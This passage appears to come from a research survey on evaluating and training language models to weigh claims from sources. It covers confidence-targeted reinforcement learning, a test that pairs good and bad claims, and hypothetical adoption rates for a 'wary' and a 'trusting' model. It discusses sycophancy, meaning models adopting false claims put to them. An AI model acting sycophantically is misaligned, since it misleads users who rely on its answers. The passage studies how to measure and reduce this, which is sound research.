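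Newer methods refine the confidence target. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning and its answer, and uses both in training. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases each answer's target partly on the model's other answers, to the same question and to different ones. The paper describes reinforcement learning that targets confidence as the leading approach to making models' responses more reliable. However, a better target can't make up for training data in which all sources are equally reliable. A natural next experiment would combine a Brier reward with the track records from *Epistemic Context Learning*, using sources that are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time.

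### Testing both kinds of error

A method that makes a model reject more false claims may also make it reject more true ones, as system prompts against sycophancy did. A test therefore has to include both. These are hypothetical results for two models:

| Model | Bad claims adopted | Good claims adopted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wary model | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
| Trusting model | 70% | 95% | 25 points |

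The trusting model distinguishes between good and bad claims five times as much as the wary model, which treats them almost alike. But the wary model looks much less sycophantic on a test with only bad claims, so a new prompt that turned the trusting model into the wary one would look like a great success on that test.

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test of this kind. The test would pair each question with a verified update, a plausible false one, insufficient evidence, and an instruction to answer as if a fictional document were true. Researchers would mark in advance which source should prevail, then report how often the model changed its answer when it should have and when it should not have. They would also vary the date, the source's origin and the instructions while keeping the possible answers the same, to separate the effect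 of a source's authority from that of persuasive wording.

The difference between the two adoption rates is a useful summary but a poor target on its own, because it doesn't show which model is better to use. That depends on how common bad claims are. Suppose every good claim would correct a wrong answer and every bad claim would replace a right one. If half the claims are good, the trusting model is right 62.5% of the time and the wary one 52.5%. If only a tenth are good, the trusting model is right 36.5% of the time and the wary one 74.5%. The trusting model does better only when more than about 42% of the claims are good.

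The difference between the two rates also shrinks when both are near 0% or 100%. Suppose a model adopts 75% of good claims and 50% of bad ones, so the odds of adopting a good claim are three times as high. If it starts adopting fewer claims but keeps that ratio, the rates might fall to 14% and 5%. The difference drops from 25 points to 9, although the model separates good claims from bad ones as well as before, measured by the odds. Reporting both rates avoids this problem. Small differences also need large samples. With 100 claims of each kind, the standard error can be about 6 points, which is larger than a difference of 5 points.

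A large difference may not mean that a model judges sources well, because it may have learned the answers in training. A test of its judgement needs questions it can't answer without the sources, such as questions about invented people, and good and bad claims that differ in their evidence. "Good" should mean well supported rather than true, because it can be reasonable to believe a false report from an excellent source. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) gives a related warning that a model's sensitivity to signs of reliability doesn't measure factual correctness.

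Adoption rates also don't measure confidence. Two models could both adopt 95% of good claims and 70% of bad ones, while one reports 95% confidence in every claim it adopts and the other reports 90% in the good claims and 55% in the bad. Only the second model's confidence would warn users about the bad claims. If the test assigns each source a known reliability, researchers can compare the change in the model's log-odds with the Bayesian benchmark. A method that reduces the shifts for reliable and unreliable sources by the same amount makes the model less trusting but no better at telling them apart.
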